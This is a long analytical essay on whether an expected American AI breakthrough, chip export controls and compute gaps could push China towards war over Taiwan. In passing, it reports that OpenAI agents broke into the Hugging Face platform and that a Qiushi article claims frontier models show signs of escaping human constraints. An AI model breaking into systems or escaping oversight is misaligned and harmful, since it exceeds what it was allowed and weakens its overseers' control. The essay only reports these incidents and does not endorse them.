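Xi's beliefs also depend on what his subordinates dare to tell him. Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official responsible for China, called him a "very isolated leader" in The Washington Times (2026). Schriver said Xi might notice tomorrow that the war with Iran had used up American munitions and decide to attack, and asked who in the Chinese system would tell him that was a bad idea.

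Rosy reports could hide China's economic troubles from Xi as well as his army's weaknesses, so isolation does not always push towards war.

At least some bad news about the military seems to reach China's leaders. ODNI reports that Chinese officials recognise that an invasion would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure. In June 2024, after nine senior officers were removed, Xi complained of "deep-seated problems" in the armed forces. He keeps purging his generals, so he probably doesn't believe everything they tell him, but the purges may also make those who remain more afraid to speak.

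### What the 2027 date means

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then led American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. American officials have since said that Xi ordered the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to be able to take the island by 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding. Beijing has never publicly confirmed the order.

If the order exists, it concerns what the army should be able to do. A confident leader would want that ability as much as a frightened one, so we can infer little from the goal about how Xi sees China's future. There may also have been an earlier deadline. James Fanell, a former intelligence chief of the US Pacific Fleet, told The Washington Times that both Xi and his predecessor, Hu Jintao, had wanted the army ready by 2020. Fanell considers this proof of a long-standing plan to take Taiwan, but if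 his account is right, that deadline passed without a war.

In its March assessment, ODNI said that China's leaders "do not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. They would prefer to take control without force, and their decision will depend on the army's readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes that this contradicts a common reading of a remark about 2027 by William Burns, a former CIA director. The assessment is consistent with the Pentagon's statement a few months earlier, reported by Reuters (2026), that China was preparing to be *able* to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027.

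Several critics in The Washington Times attacked the politics of the analyst who reportedly drafted the Taiwan section, which has no bearing on whether he was right. Others made better points. Carl Schuster, a retired naval intelligence officer, accepts that there is no set date for an invasion but worries that Beijing could decide at some point between 2027 and 2030 that "the moment is now". The report's word "currently" allows for that. Hioe (2026) complains that ODNI gives Taiwan only five paragraphs and does not mention a blockade. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, adds that China's capacity to invade keeps growing and that its navy expects a new type of amphibious assault ship in 2027.

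The argument revived in October, when *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, quoted unnamed current and former American officials who now think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely. Three weeks later, Liu (2026) called the 2027 countdown a mirage in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*. On 27 October, General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, said that his forces were still working towards 2027, but he called it a deadline for American readiness, not a forecast of war (*Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?*, 2026). His position is compatible with the officials' view, because an army has to prepare even for unlikely wars, especially when the other side chooses when they start.

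Liu's own evidence is the building boom in Fujian, where he grew up, which lies opposite Taiwan. China is expanding an airport there three kilometres from Kinmen, an island that Taiwan controls, and laying new high-speed railways along the coast. Liu argues that a government expecting war would not invest so much within range of enemy guns. His argument is suggestive, but provincial planners would not know about a secret decision to invade, and an army could use the railways.

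### Purges and exercises

The officials who spoke to Reuters gave two reasons for expecting delay, neither related to Chinese growth. They said Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election, and that Xi's anti-corruption campaign has set back the army's preparations. Investigations and expulsions have left the seven-member Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, with only two active members, including Xi.

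Xi's military purges are some of the best evidence against the idea that he sees a window for war closing in the next few years. A leader who thought 2027 or 2028 was his last good chance would be reluctant to remove almost his whole high command in the years before it. He might do so if he thought the existing generals would lose anyway, or if he feared them more than missing the chance. But either reason would mean he was willing to let much of the window pass.

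China's exercises around Taiwan were smaller and less threatening in 2025 than in previous years, and recovered somewhat in 2026. A country increasingly panicked about decline would probably do more each year. Beijing's sharpest recent escalation came in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. Czin and Matthias attribute it to the circumstances of that visit rather than to any view of who was rising or declining. One American official thought Chinese commanders were dissatisfied with their readiness and had learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that an invasion must succeed quickly, both of which would make them want more time.

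### Three clocks

People who warn that Beijing is running out of time often conflate the beliefs that China is declining overall, that peaceful unification is becoming less likely, and that Xi is getting old. Any one of these beliefs alone could lead Chinese leaders to think they have limited time to act.

The peaking-China thesis depends on Chinese leaders believing that their country is in overall decline, and of the beliefs attributed to them, this one has the least evidence. Even a leader who believed it would have no reason to hurry while China's chances against Taiwan in particular were still improving.

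Beijing has much better grounds for thinking that Taiwan is drifting away, for reasons that don't depend on how fast China is growing. The governing Democratic Progressive Party promotes a separate Taiwanese identity and may win a fourth term in 2028. One of the American officials said that if it does, "2028 becomes pretty sporty". Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in November 2025 that an invasion of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which could give her government legal grounds to use force. ODNI thinks China is probably worried that her words will encourage Taiwan's independence movement.

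Despair about peaceful unification removes one of Beijing's reasons to wait, but it does not by itself create a reason to hurry, since Beijing could still wait for its army to improve. China would lose its chance to take Taiwan only if something happened that it could not later reverse, such as a formal declaration of independence, an American defence treaty or enough new weapons on the island to make an invasion hopeless.

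Beijing also acts as if it has not given up on persuasion. Liu reports that it pays companies in Fujian to hire young Taiwanese. The new five-year plan's chapter on Taiwan is titled "Peaceful Development of Cross-Strait Relations and Advancement of National Reunification", according to EUCLERA's *The Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Xi spoke in similar terms in late September. Since his trip to Beijing in May, Trump has held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, calling it a "negotiating chip". Beijing would be foolish to start a war while it might get such concessions by talking. In March, a Chinese government spokeswoman nonetheless repeated that China would "never promise to renounce the use of force".

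Xi's own age is a third source of time pressure. Ian Langford, a professor at UNSW Sydney, argued in Asia Times after the military parade of September 2025 that Xi is in a race to secure his place in history, and that taking Taiwan would raise him above Mao. Langford also cites China's ageing population and American rearmament, but Xi could have this personal motive without either. Xi is 73 and will be 96 in 2049, the year by which China says it must unify with Taiwan to complete its "national rejuvenation". If he wants the credit himself, he has to act well before that deadline, however fast China is rising and whoever governs Taiwan.

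The evidence that Xi thinks this way is thin. Hass points out that Xi's two predecessors also linked Taiwan to national rejuvenation, so the link is not a sign of personal ambition. Trump said in 2025 that Xi had promised not to invade while Trump was in office. If Xi meant it, he is willing to wait until January 2029, when he will be 75. Concern for legacy can also make a leader cautious, because he will be remembered mainly for the defeat if he loses a war over Taiwan. Dying with the island still separate would only leave the problem where Mao and Deng left it.

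## How an expected American AI breakthrough would change the calculation

Ageing gives Beijing little reason to hurry, but an American breakthrough in AI could weaken China's position within a few years. The prospect of one might therefore give Chinese leaders a deadline that the figures on growth and births don't, and it could do so even if China had not peaked.

### A faster decline than ageing

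A technological breakthrough could produce the large, rapid shift in power that Powell's condition for war requires. If American companies built AGI first, the United States could use it for weapons design, intelligence and logistics while China still relied mainly on people.

The number of AI systems at work would depend on computing power. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, which speeds up its progress. It can also put more AI workers into the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. As AI improves, having more chips gives a country a greater advantage in speed and manpower.

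An AI lead might matter soonest in cyberwarfare. *America is still beating China in the AI race*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, suggests that a country with the best models may be able to hack anyone who defends with weaker ones. Nuclear weapons would offer little protection, since a government would be very unlikely to launch them over emptied bank accounts. The post's example is a Chinese attack on the United States, but the United States could also attack China this way, and a Chinese commander would worry less about banks than about losing communications during a landing. If AI instead helps defenders more, by finding and fixing flaws before anyone exploits them, the lead would matter much less.

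The most alarming possibility is that the American lead would be permanent. This could happen through what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system is good enough at AI research to build a better system, which then builds an even better one. China can hope that its rivals' populations will age as its own does, but if it had fallen behind a rival with self-improving AI, it might gain nothing by waiting.

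The expected American breakthrough is the weakest part of the case. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that AI-driven discoveries will spread rapidly to America's rivals, which would leave Washington only a short time to turn each one into military strength. But a temporary lead could still frighten Beijing if Washington used it to make a lasting change, such as arming Taiwan so well that an invasion became hopeless.

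### How far ahead the United States is

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American labs often withhold their best models for months while Chinese labs release theirs quickly. Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports three to six months.

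Chinese labs keep their lag to well under a year, a gap that seems too short to fight a war over, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In one study, 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's best model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic, a leading American lab, reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Chinese labs also save money by buying training data months after American labs have paid full price for it. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without these methods.

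American labs are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that this crackdown and export controls could together extend the lag to nine months.

The gap in computing power is far wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its buildings could use, then calculated how many Huawei chips that power would run. They estimate that those chips would equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7%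 of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

Comparing two sites can mislead, since a country might spread its chips over many smaller ones, but national estimates also show a large American lead. Wang puts it at about seven to one and Parrack at nine to one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared only the leading labs and found a ratio of about 16 to one, even after counting the computing power that Chinese labs rent abroad.

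A 16-fold advantage in chips gives a lead of only about 13 months because each step up in ability takes several times more computing than the last. The think tank estimates that distillation then cuts that lead by about half. This helps Beijing as long as each advance keeps requiring much more computing and models remain easy to copy.

Huawei is unlikely to close the chip gap soon. Epoch AI calculates that even if the company smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China will make in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. China's shortage of this memory is easing, but Nvidia is getting steadily more computing out of each gigabyte. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that China's AI chip shortage will worsen because demand is growing faster than Huawei can increase production.

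### Why expectations moved in 2026

At the start of the year, forecasters were becoming less worried about an imminent breakthrough. The AI Futures Project, a research group, had published a scenario in April 2025 in which AI began to take over its own development in 2027. In an update at the end of December, the group moved its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034, as The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

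The group then reversed course. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the expected date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August. In November, all the forecasters in the latest update said that an AI system able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

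Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on research inside Anthropic. According to a summary by the blogger thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times), and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already moved his forecast for self-improving AI from 2028 to 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026).

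A seven-month lag matters more when progress is faster. If American labs now advance twice as fast and Chinese labs stay seven months behind, the difference in what their models can do has doubled. The American advantage can therefore grow even while the measured lag stays the same.

Not everyone accepts the shorter dates. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam is more skeptical. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. It finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in messy real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap widened from June to October. But Naam uses little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so he and METR could both be right about the firms they looked at.

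These are mostly American forecasts, and Beijing may not share them. Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI.

### Fighting before the breakthrough or fighting to stop it

A Chinese leader who did expect a breakthrough could have a *timing motive* to fight over Taiwan before AI makes the United States too strong to face. This is the ordinary motive for preventive war with a new cause, and it would exist even if Taiwan made no advanced chips. It gives Beijing a reason to act only if China can win now, and it disappears once the United States has its advantage.

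The same leader could have a *denial motive*, which is to delay or prevent the breakthrough by fighting over Taiwan and cutting the United States off from the chips its AI depends on. China would not have to capture the island, since a blockade or missile strikes might stop the chip factories. The motive also does not depend on decline, because a China that was gaining on the United States in every other respect could still want to stop an American breakthrough.

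New chip factories in Arizona would gradually remove the denial motive, because a war over Taiwan would no longer stop American AI. They would not weaken the timing motive and might strengthen it, since a secure supply of chips makes an American breakthrough more likely. The denial motive also gives Beijing a reason to act before the factories are finished, regardless of Chinese growth.

### Taiwan's silicon shield

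*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) makes the clearest argument of this kind. People have long called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because a war would cut off chips that China needs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the industry may be turning into a reason to attack.

Many American policymakers now believe that AGI may arrive within a few years and that whoever gets it first could gain a decisive advantage. They have therefore supported faster AI development at home and tried to slow it in China.

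The most powerful American AI chips come mostly from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and export controls keep them from China. Chinese firms have run short of computing power, and DeepSeek had to delay a model as a result. China therefore has less to lose than before if TSMC's factories stop, while the United States has more.

If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is close to an AI breakthrough and that China can't keep up, they may look for ways to slow American AI, just as Washington has tried to slow China's. Taking Taiwan would let them do that and achieve unification at the same time.

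Powers-Riggs and Bresnick then explain that Beijing might hurry because each new American chip plant after 2030 will reduce what China could gain by cutting off the supply from Taiwan. They doubt that the United States will be meaningfully independent of Taiwan's factories before then. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in 2025 and has committed more than $100 billion to expand there, but those chips still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins finished chips to memory and other parts.

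They also note that several dates fall close together: the Chinese army's 2027 goal, the party congress later that year, and the American and Taiwanese elections of 2028. This adds less to their argument than it seems to, because the 2027 goal is not a date for war and Taiwan's election gives Beijing a reason to wait.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that political factors will "undoubtedly be the most important considerations" for Beijing, with AI as an additional incentive. They also list reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy, corruption in the army and its lack of combat experience. Beijing may also think that Americans are exaggerating how close AGI is, and may prefer to use AI in robotics and industry.

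Their argument is mostly about denial. It gives China a reason to act before about 2030 that doesn't depend on the peaking-China thesis's claims about growth or population. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which argues against American export controls, warns of the same danger. It says that if Beijing thought American firms using TSMC's chips were nearing AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered. The paper blames the controls directly for this risk, but that puts too much of the blame on them. Without controls, American firms might still reach AGI first, and they would still depend on Taiwan. But China would then have a good reason not to destroy Taiwan's chip supply, because it would lose its own supply along with America's.

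### Chips as a closing market

Beckley's condition that markets are closing covers access to supplies as well as sales. China's record exports fit this condition poorly, but its trouble buying advanced chips fits it much better.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. In April 2025 it banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It has since relaxed some of the controls. Chinese firms legally avoided the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries.

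A new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close that route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China count as Chinese. The rule can also cover chips already in place if the data centre starts using them for such customers.

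The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at only about 750 H100 chips, which is less than 1% of the capacity at Horinger. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so the effects should start to show in February 2027. The rule also covers training models for Chinese firms, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so data centres can't avoid it by training the models themselves instead of renting out the chips.

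If the rule stopped China from renting any computing power abroad and China found no substitute, it would lose nearly a third of the computing power it could have expected by the end of 2027. In October, before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress forecast that China's computing power would grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million by that date. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the forecast, rented foreign capacity would supply 2.8 million of that total, up from one million this year.

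A chip cutoff would differ from the 1941 oil embargo on Japan because oil is used up, while chips keep working after the supply stops. Even without rented capacity, China would have the equivalent of about six million H100s at the end of 2027, well above what it has now. Its computing power would still be growing, though more slowly than America's, and nothing would force Beijing to act by a particular month.

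Washington has also not fully cut off chip sales to China, and Beijing is itself blocking some of them. Since January, Washington has considered applications, subject to conditions, to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. Meanwhile, Chinese regulators have told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. In *Can China's chips power its AI boom?*, the state-run Global Times maintains that domestic chips are increasingly able to support the country's AI industry. By turning away foreign chips, China is not behaving like Japan in 1941, though it may be rejecting them because it expects Washington to cut off the supply anyway.

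The November rule further weakens the silicon shield. TSMC probably makes most of the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, so until now those firms had an interest in keeping its factories running. That interest will shrink if they can no longer use the chips. Some of the shield remains, because Chinese manufacturers also import many ordinary chips, and a war would interrupt those imports.

### The worked example with a breakthrough

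The invented numbers from the earlier example can illustrate how confident Beijing would have to be of a breakthrough before war looked better than any credible deal. The stake is 100, each side would lose 15 by fighting, and China has a 50% chance of winning now. A credible deal therefore remains possible unless China expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 30 percentage points.

Suppose that China's chance will fall to 40% if there is no American breakthrough and to 10% if there is one. Let r be the probability of a breakthrough. China's expected later chance of winning is then 40(1 − r) + 10r, or 40 − 30r. The expected fall from today's 50% is

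50 − (40 − 30r) = 10 + 30r

This passes 30 when r is greater than two-thirds. If Beijing thinks a breakthrough is less likely than that, its opponents can still credibly offer it enough to prevent a war.

If there were no slow decline, China's chance would stay at 50% without a breakthrough and still fall to 10% with one. The expected fall would be 40r percentage points, and r would have to be greater than three-quarters.

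| Probability of a breakthrough (r) | Expected fall with slow decline | Expected fall without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 25 | 20 |
| 2/3 | 30 | 27 |
| 3/4 | 32.5 | 30 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |

Slow decline and a possible American breakthrough both add to China's expected fall, so a China that is already declining needs less confidence in a breakthrough before it prefers to fight. But slow decline lowers that threshold only from 75% to 67%. It contributes 10(1 − r) to the expected fall, where r is the probability of a breakthrough, so it matters less as the breakthrough becomes more certain. If China were sure of an American breakthrough, it would have the same reason to fight whether or not it had peaked.

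The result depends heavily on the cost of war. If a war cost each side only 10, a breakthrough would need to be just over one-third likely to rule out a deal. If it cost each side 25, even a certain breakthrough would leave room for a deal, since the largest possible fall is 40 and peace would save 50. A war that might turn nuclear could easily cost more than that.

The example so far covers only the timing motive. To add the denial motive, suppose that cutting off American chips would be worth another 10 to China, raising the value of fighting now from 35 to 45. China's opponents can credibly leave it 55 − 30r in a later deal, so war becomes its better choice once r passes one-third, half the previous threshold. This is a much bigger change than slow decline makes, but it depends entirely on how long a war would hold American AI back.

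In the example, r may be lower than the forecast probability of AGI, because a breakthrough means one that cuts China's chance of winning a war over Taiwan to 10%, and a system that can automate office work might not do that. Even the top of the AI Futures Project's range, 65% before 2028, is just below two-thirds. If Beijing accepted that figure and thought such a system had an even chance of transforming the military balance, r would be about 33% and the expected fall would be about 20 points, twice what slow decline produces alone but still not enough to rule out a deal. Over a longer period r could be much higher, since most of the forecasters who doubt 2027 expect the breakthrough later.

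Uncertainty about r is a reason to wait, provided Beijing would get some warning of a breakthrough. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved by several years between December and November, and they could move back. A leader who went to war because of such a forecast might be acting on a breakthrough that would not have come. But a landing takes months to prepare, and American labs often keep their strongest models secret for months, so a leader who waited for clear proof might get it too late to act.

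Fearon recommends that the side gaining power restrain itself, which in AI could mean developing more slowly or selling more chips to China. American policy mostly does the opposite. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible", so that democracies have room to slow down for safety. That may be sensible for safety, but it would also make China's decline in relative power steeper.

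One advantage of chip sales over a promise of restraint is that the next president could not take back chips already delivered. They would also be a large concession. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029, and opposes the sale for that reason.

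## Whether Beijing expects a breakthrough and whether AI could offset decline

An American breakthrough in AI can frighten Chinese leaders into a war only if they see it coming and doubt that China could soon match it. Their statements and spending suggest that most of them neither expect such a breakthrough nor doubt that China could soon match one, though their private views are largely hidden. AI also gives them a reason for hope, because it might make up for some of the labor China has lost as its young population has shrunk.

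### What Xi has said

According to Taiwan's United Daily News, AI is the only frontier technology on which the Politburo has held two study sessions, in October 2018 and April 2025. At these sessions an expert lectures the party's leaders and Xi then speaks. In 2018 he called AI a way to win the initiative in global technological competition. The official summary of the 2025 session, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), does not mention AGI. It shows that Xi wants China to "win superiority" in AI, but he asks mostly for better chips, basic software, trained people and wider use in industry.

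ChinaTalk, in *Xi Jinping's readout after an AI "study session"*, describes that summary as one of Xi's very few direct statements on the subject. In January 2026, TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026) reports, he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and likened it to the industrial revolution and the early internet. Both spread to every large economy over decades without giving the country where they began a permanent monopoly.

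In the same speech Xi warned provincial governments against reckless spending, after an earlier rush had left data centres with idle computing power. A leader who thought AGI was two years away would probably worry more about having too few data centres than too many.

### AI Plus and the five-year plan

China's AI policy centres on "AI Plus", a programme to put AI to work across the economy, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025. It aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% "penetration" by 2027 and 90% by 2030. At Davos in January, the Chinese professor Gong Ke said the programme is about spreading AI rather than building AGI (Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026)). Premier Li Qiang pressed for large-scale commercial use at a State Council study session in February, the Hong Kong news service etnet reported.

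According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), Washington is betting that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while Beijing is betting that wide adoption will count for more. A government betting on adoption has much less reason to panic when a foreign laboratory announces a better model.

The current five-year plan mentions AGI in a clause about exploring "development paths" for it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds that the wording sets no near-term timetable and expresses no confidence in any single route. The Chinese term can also be translated as "general artificial intelligence", which may not mean the same thing as AGI does in English.

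China's five-year plan gives AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* contains one American-style reaction, that the planners probably don't understand AGI. They may instead understand the American argument and disagree with it.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, makes the best case on the other side. He considers AGI a top priority of the party's technology planners. The city of Beijing and the science ministry have backed an institute for general AI since 2020, and Johnson traces the ambition to the national AI plan of 2017. That plan, as the Jamestown Foundation quotes it, refers to "general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", so the translation problem affects his evidence too. The institute still shows that the state wants AGI. But a state can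 fund research for decades without expecting quick success, so this is weak evidence about whether Chinese leaders think an American breakthrough is near.

### Companies that aim higher

Some Chinese companies talk about AI much as American laboratories do. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in a talk quoted by Personal Learnings that the industry now regards AGI as a certainty, and that AI would then surpass human intelligence and improve itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Wu is clearly an exception.

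Others expect slower change. Chen Deli of DeepSeek said in November 2025 that AI might eliminate most jobs in 10 to 20 years, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Some engineers interviewed for Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) thought an existential threat was still distant.

These views matter because ministers listen to company founders, and founders whose laboratories are short of chips have an incentive to tell them that AGI is close. But a company's ambition is not state policy, and Beijing can let Alibaba pursue superintelligence while judging its own officials by how many factories use AI.

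### Reasons to think an American lead would not last

Chinese strategists know the theory that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University, who often talks with officials at the state planning commission, explains it and attributes it to Americans. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares it to a Daoist search for immortality. He thinks AI may keep approaching the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass human abilities, without ever reaching it. He expects America's AI bubble to burst before 2030. Meanwhile, Chinese companies can deny American firms the monopoly they hope for by giving their models away.

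Di published this in September 2025, and advances over the following year make his curve that never arrives look less plausible. His point about monopoly has held up better. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on one index of model intelligence in July 2026 but had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A laboratory that copies others has to keep doing so to stay near the frontier, but it can get close each time.

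Yang Jianlei, writing in June in the party theory magazine *Red Flag Manuscript*, admits that China has relied on "follower" innovation and that foreigners still control the supply of the best training chips. Yang regards this as a weakness to overcome, but being able to follow also gives a government deciding whether to fight a reason to wait. If China can reproduce an American advance within a year, waiting would leave it behind for no more than a year, which would do far less harm than a failed invasion.

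Copying might not work for the most important advance, a self-improving AI system. If an American company kept such a system to itself, Chinese firms would have no outputs to train on. By the time they worked out the method, the American system might be much further ahead. The patient view therefore depends on breakthroughs reaching customers, or at least leaking, as most have so far.

### What changed in 2026

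Chinese officials changed their thinking about AI this year, but mostly about its dangers. JPMorganChase reports that some in China called Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds software flaws better than human experts, a "reverse DeepSeek". Mythos showed how far behind China was, whereas DeepSeek had surprised Americans in 2025 by showing how close it was.

In a September article, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six threats from AI. *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, a report in the US-based newspaper World Journal, calls the article Beijing's most senior and detailed statement on AI's security risks. Chen named Mythos as a danger to cybersecurity. He also accused unnamed countries of using their lead in AI to impose technology controls and monopolise standards, and said that AI had moved from a supporting role to a key one in the war with Iran. So at least one senior official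 thinks an American lead can hurt China now. But even a temporary lead could do all the harm he lists, and much of the article concerns threats to the party's rule.

The language became more dramatic in mid-November, when Qiushi warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. An article on Qiushi's website repeated the warning on 27 November and added that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the journal may have been giving its own view.

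Qiushi did not call for a slowdown. An earlier article on its website, written after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, called loss of control a "real" risk but insisted that development continue. When American executives proposed slowing down in September, the state newspaper China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance (CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

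Chinese leaders could believe that AI might escape its makers' control without believing that its makers will use it to rule the world. An American system that nobody could control would give Washington no lasting advantage. Fear for its own survival might still give Beijing a reason to interfere, but so far Chinese leaders have responded with talks. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi set up the dialogue and the channel at their September summit. The White House says they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump already preferred that term, so the agreed wording reveals little about what Xi expects.

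Less than three weeks later, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang went back to describing AI as a force behind "technological revolution and industrial transformation", according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Xi had used almost the same phrase at both Politburo sessions. Brian Tse, who runs the safety consultancy Concordia AI, says in Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* that Beijing sees AI as like electricity, "not a 'god-in-a-box'". He adds that this year's incidents and jumps in ability, along with the automation of AI research, have made AI a higher priority for Beijing.

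### What outsiders cannot know

Nobody outside the leadership knows what Chinese intelligence agencies tell Xi about American AI laboratories, or whether military planners have studied going to war to stop them. Beijing has not published the lectures from the Politburo sessions either. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say it is debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is imminent, and warn that faster American progress, tighter export controls and heated talk in Washington could make him reconsider.

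Beijing's silence about AGI is weak evidence of what it expects, because a government that feared an American breakthrough would have good reason not to say so. Its behaviour is slightly better evidence. Beijing's ban on foreign chips in new state-funded data centres leaves Chinese laboratories with less computing power now in return for a stronger chip industry later. This makes sense for a government that expects the contest to last decades, but it would be a serious mistake if the contest ended in 2028.

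Spending is harder to interpret. According to Boston Consulting Group figures that Ang cites, the biggest American technology firms invested more than $400 billion in capital projects in 2025, while the biggest Chinese ones invested $63 billion. Chinese firms may have spent less because they expect less from AI, or because they couldn't buy the chips.

Xi probably thinks AI will be among the most important technologies of the century and doubts that one country will win the AI race outright. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, goes further, saying both governments believe that whoever has the most powerful AI will win the coming decades. Chinese officials' public statements support only the weaker claim that falling behind would be damaging.

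### How AI could push China's peak back

Ageing reduces national power mainly by leaving fewer workers to produce goods, pay taxes and look after the old. AI could help with each of these. Robots can take over jobs in factories and warehouses, software can let a smaller office staff do more, and machines that lift patients or detect falls could let one carer look after more people.

Di describes a café in a Chinese robotics firm where two robotic arms can make a thousand drinks a day, and the human "manager" only restocks supplies. If most of the economy were this automated, a shrinking workforce would matter much less.

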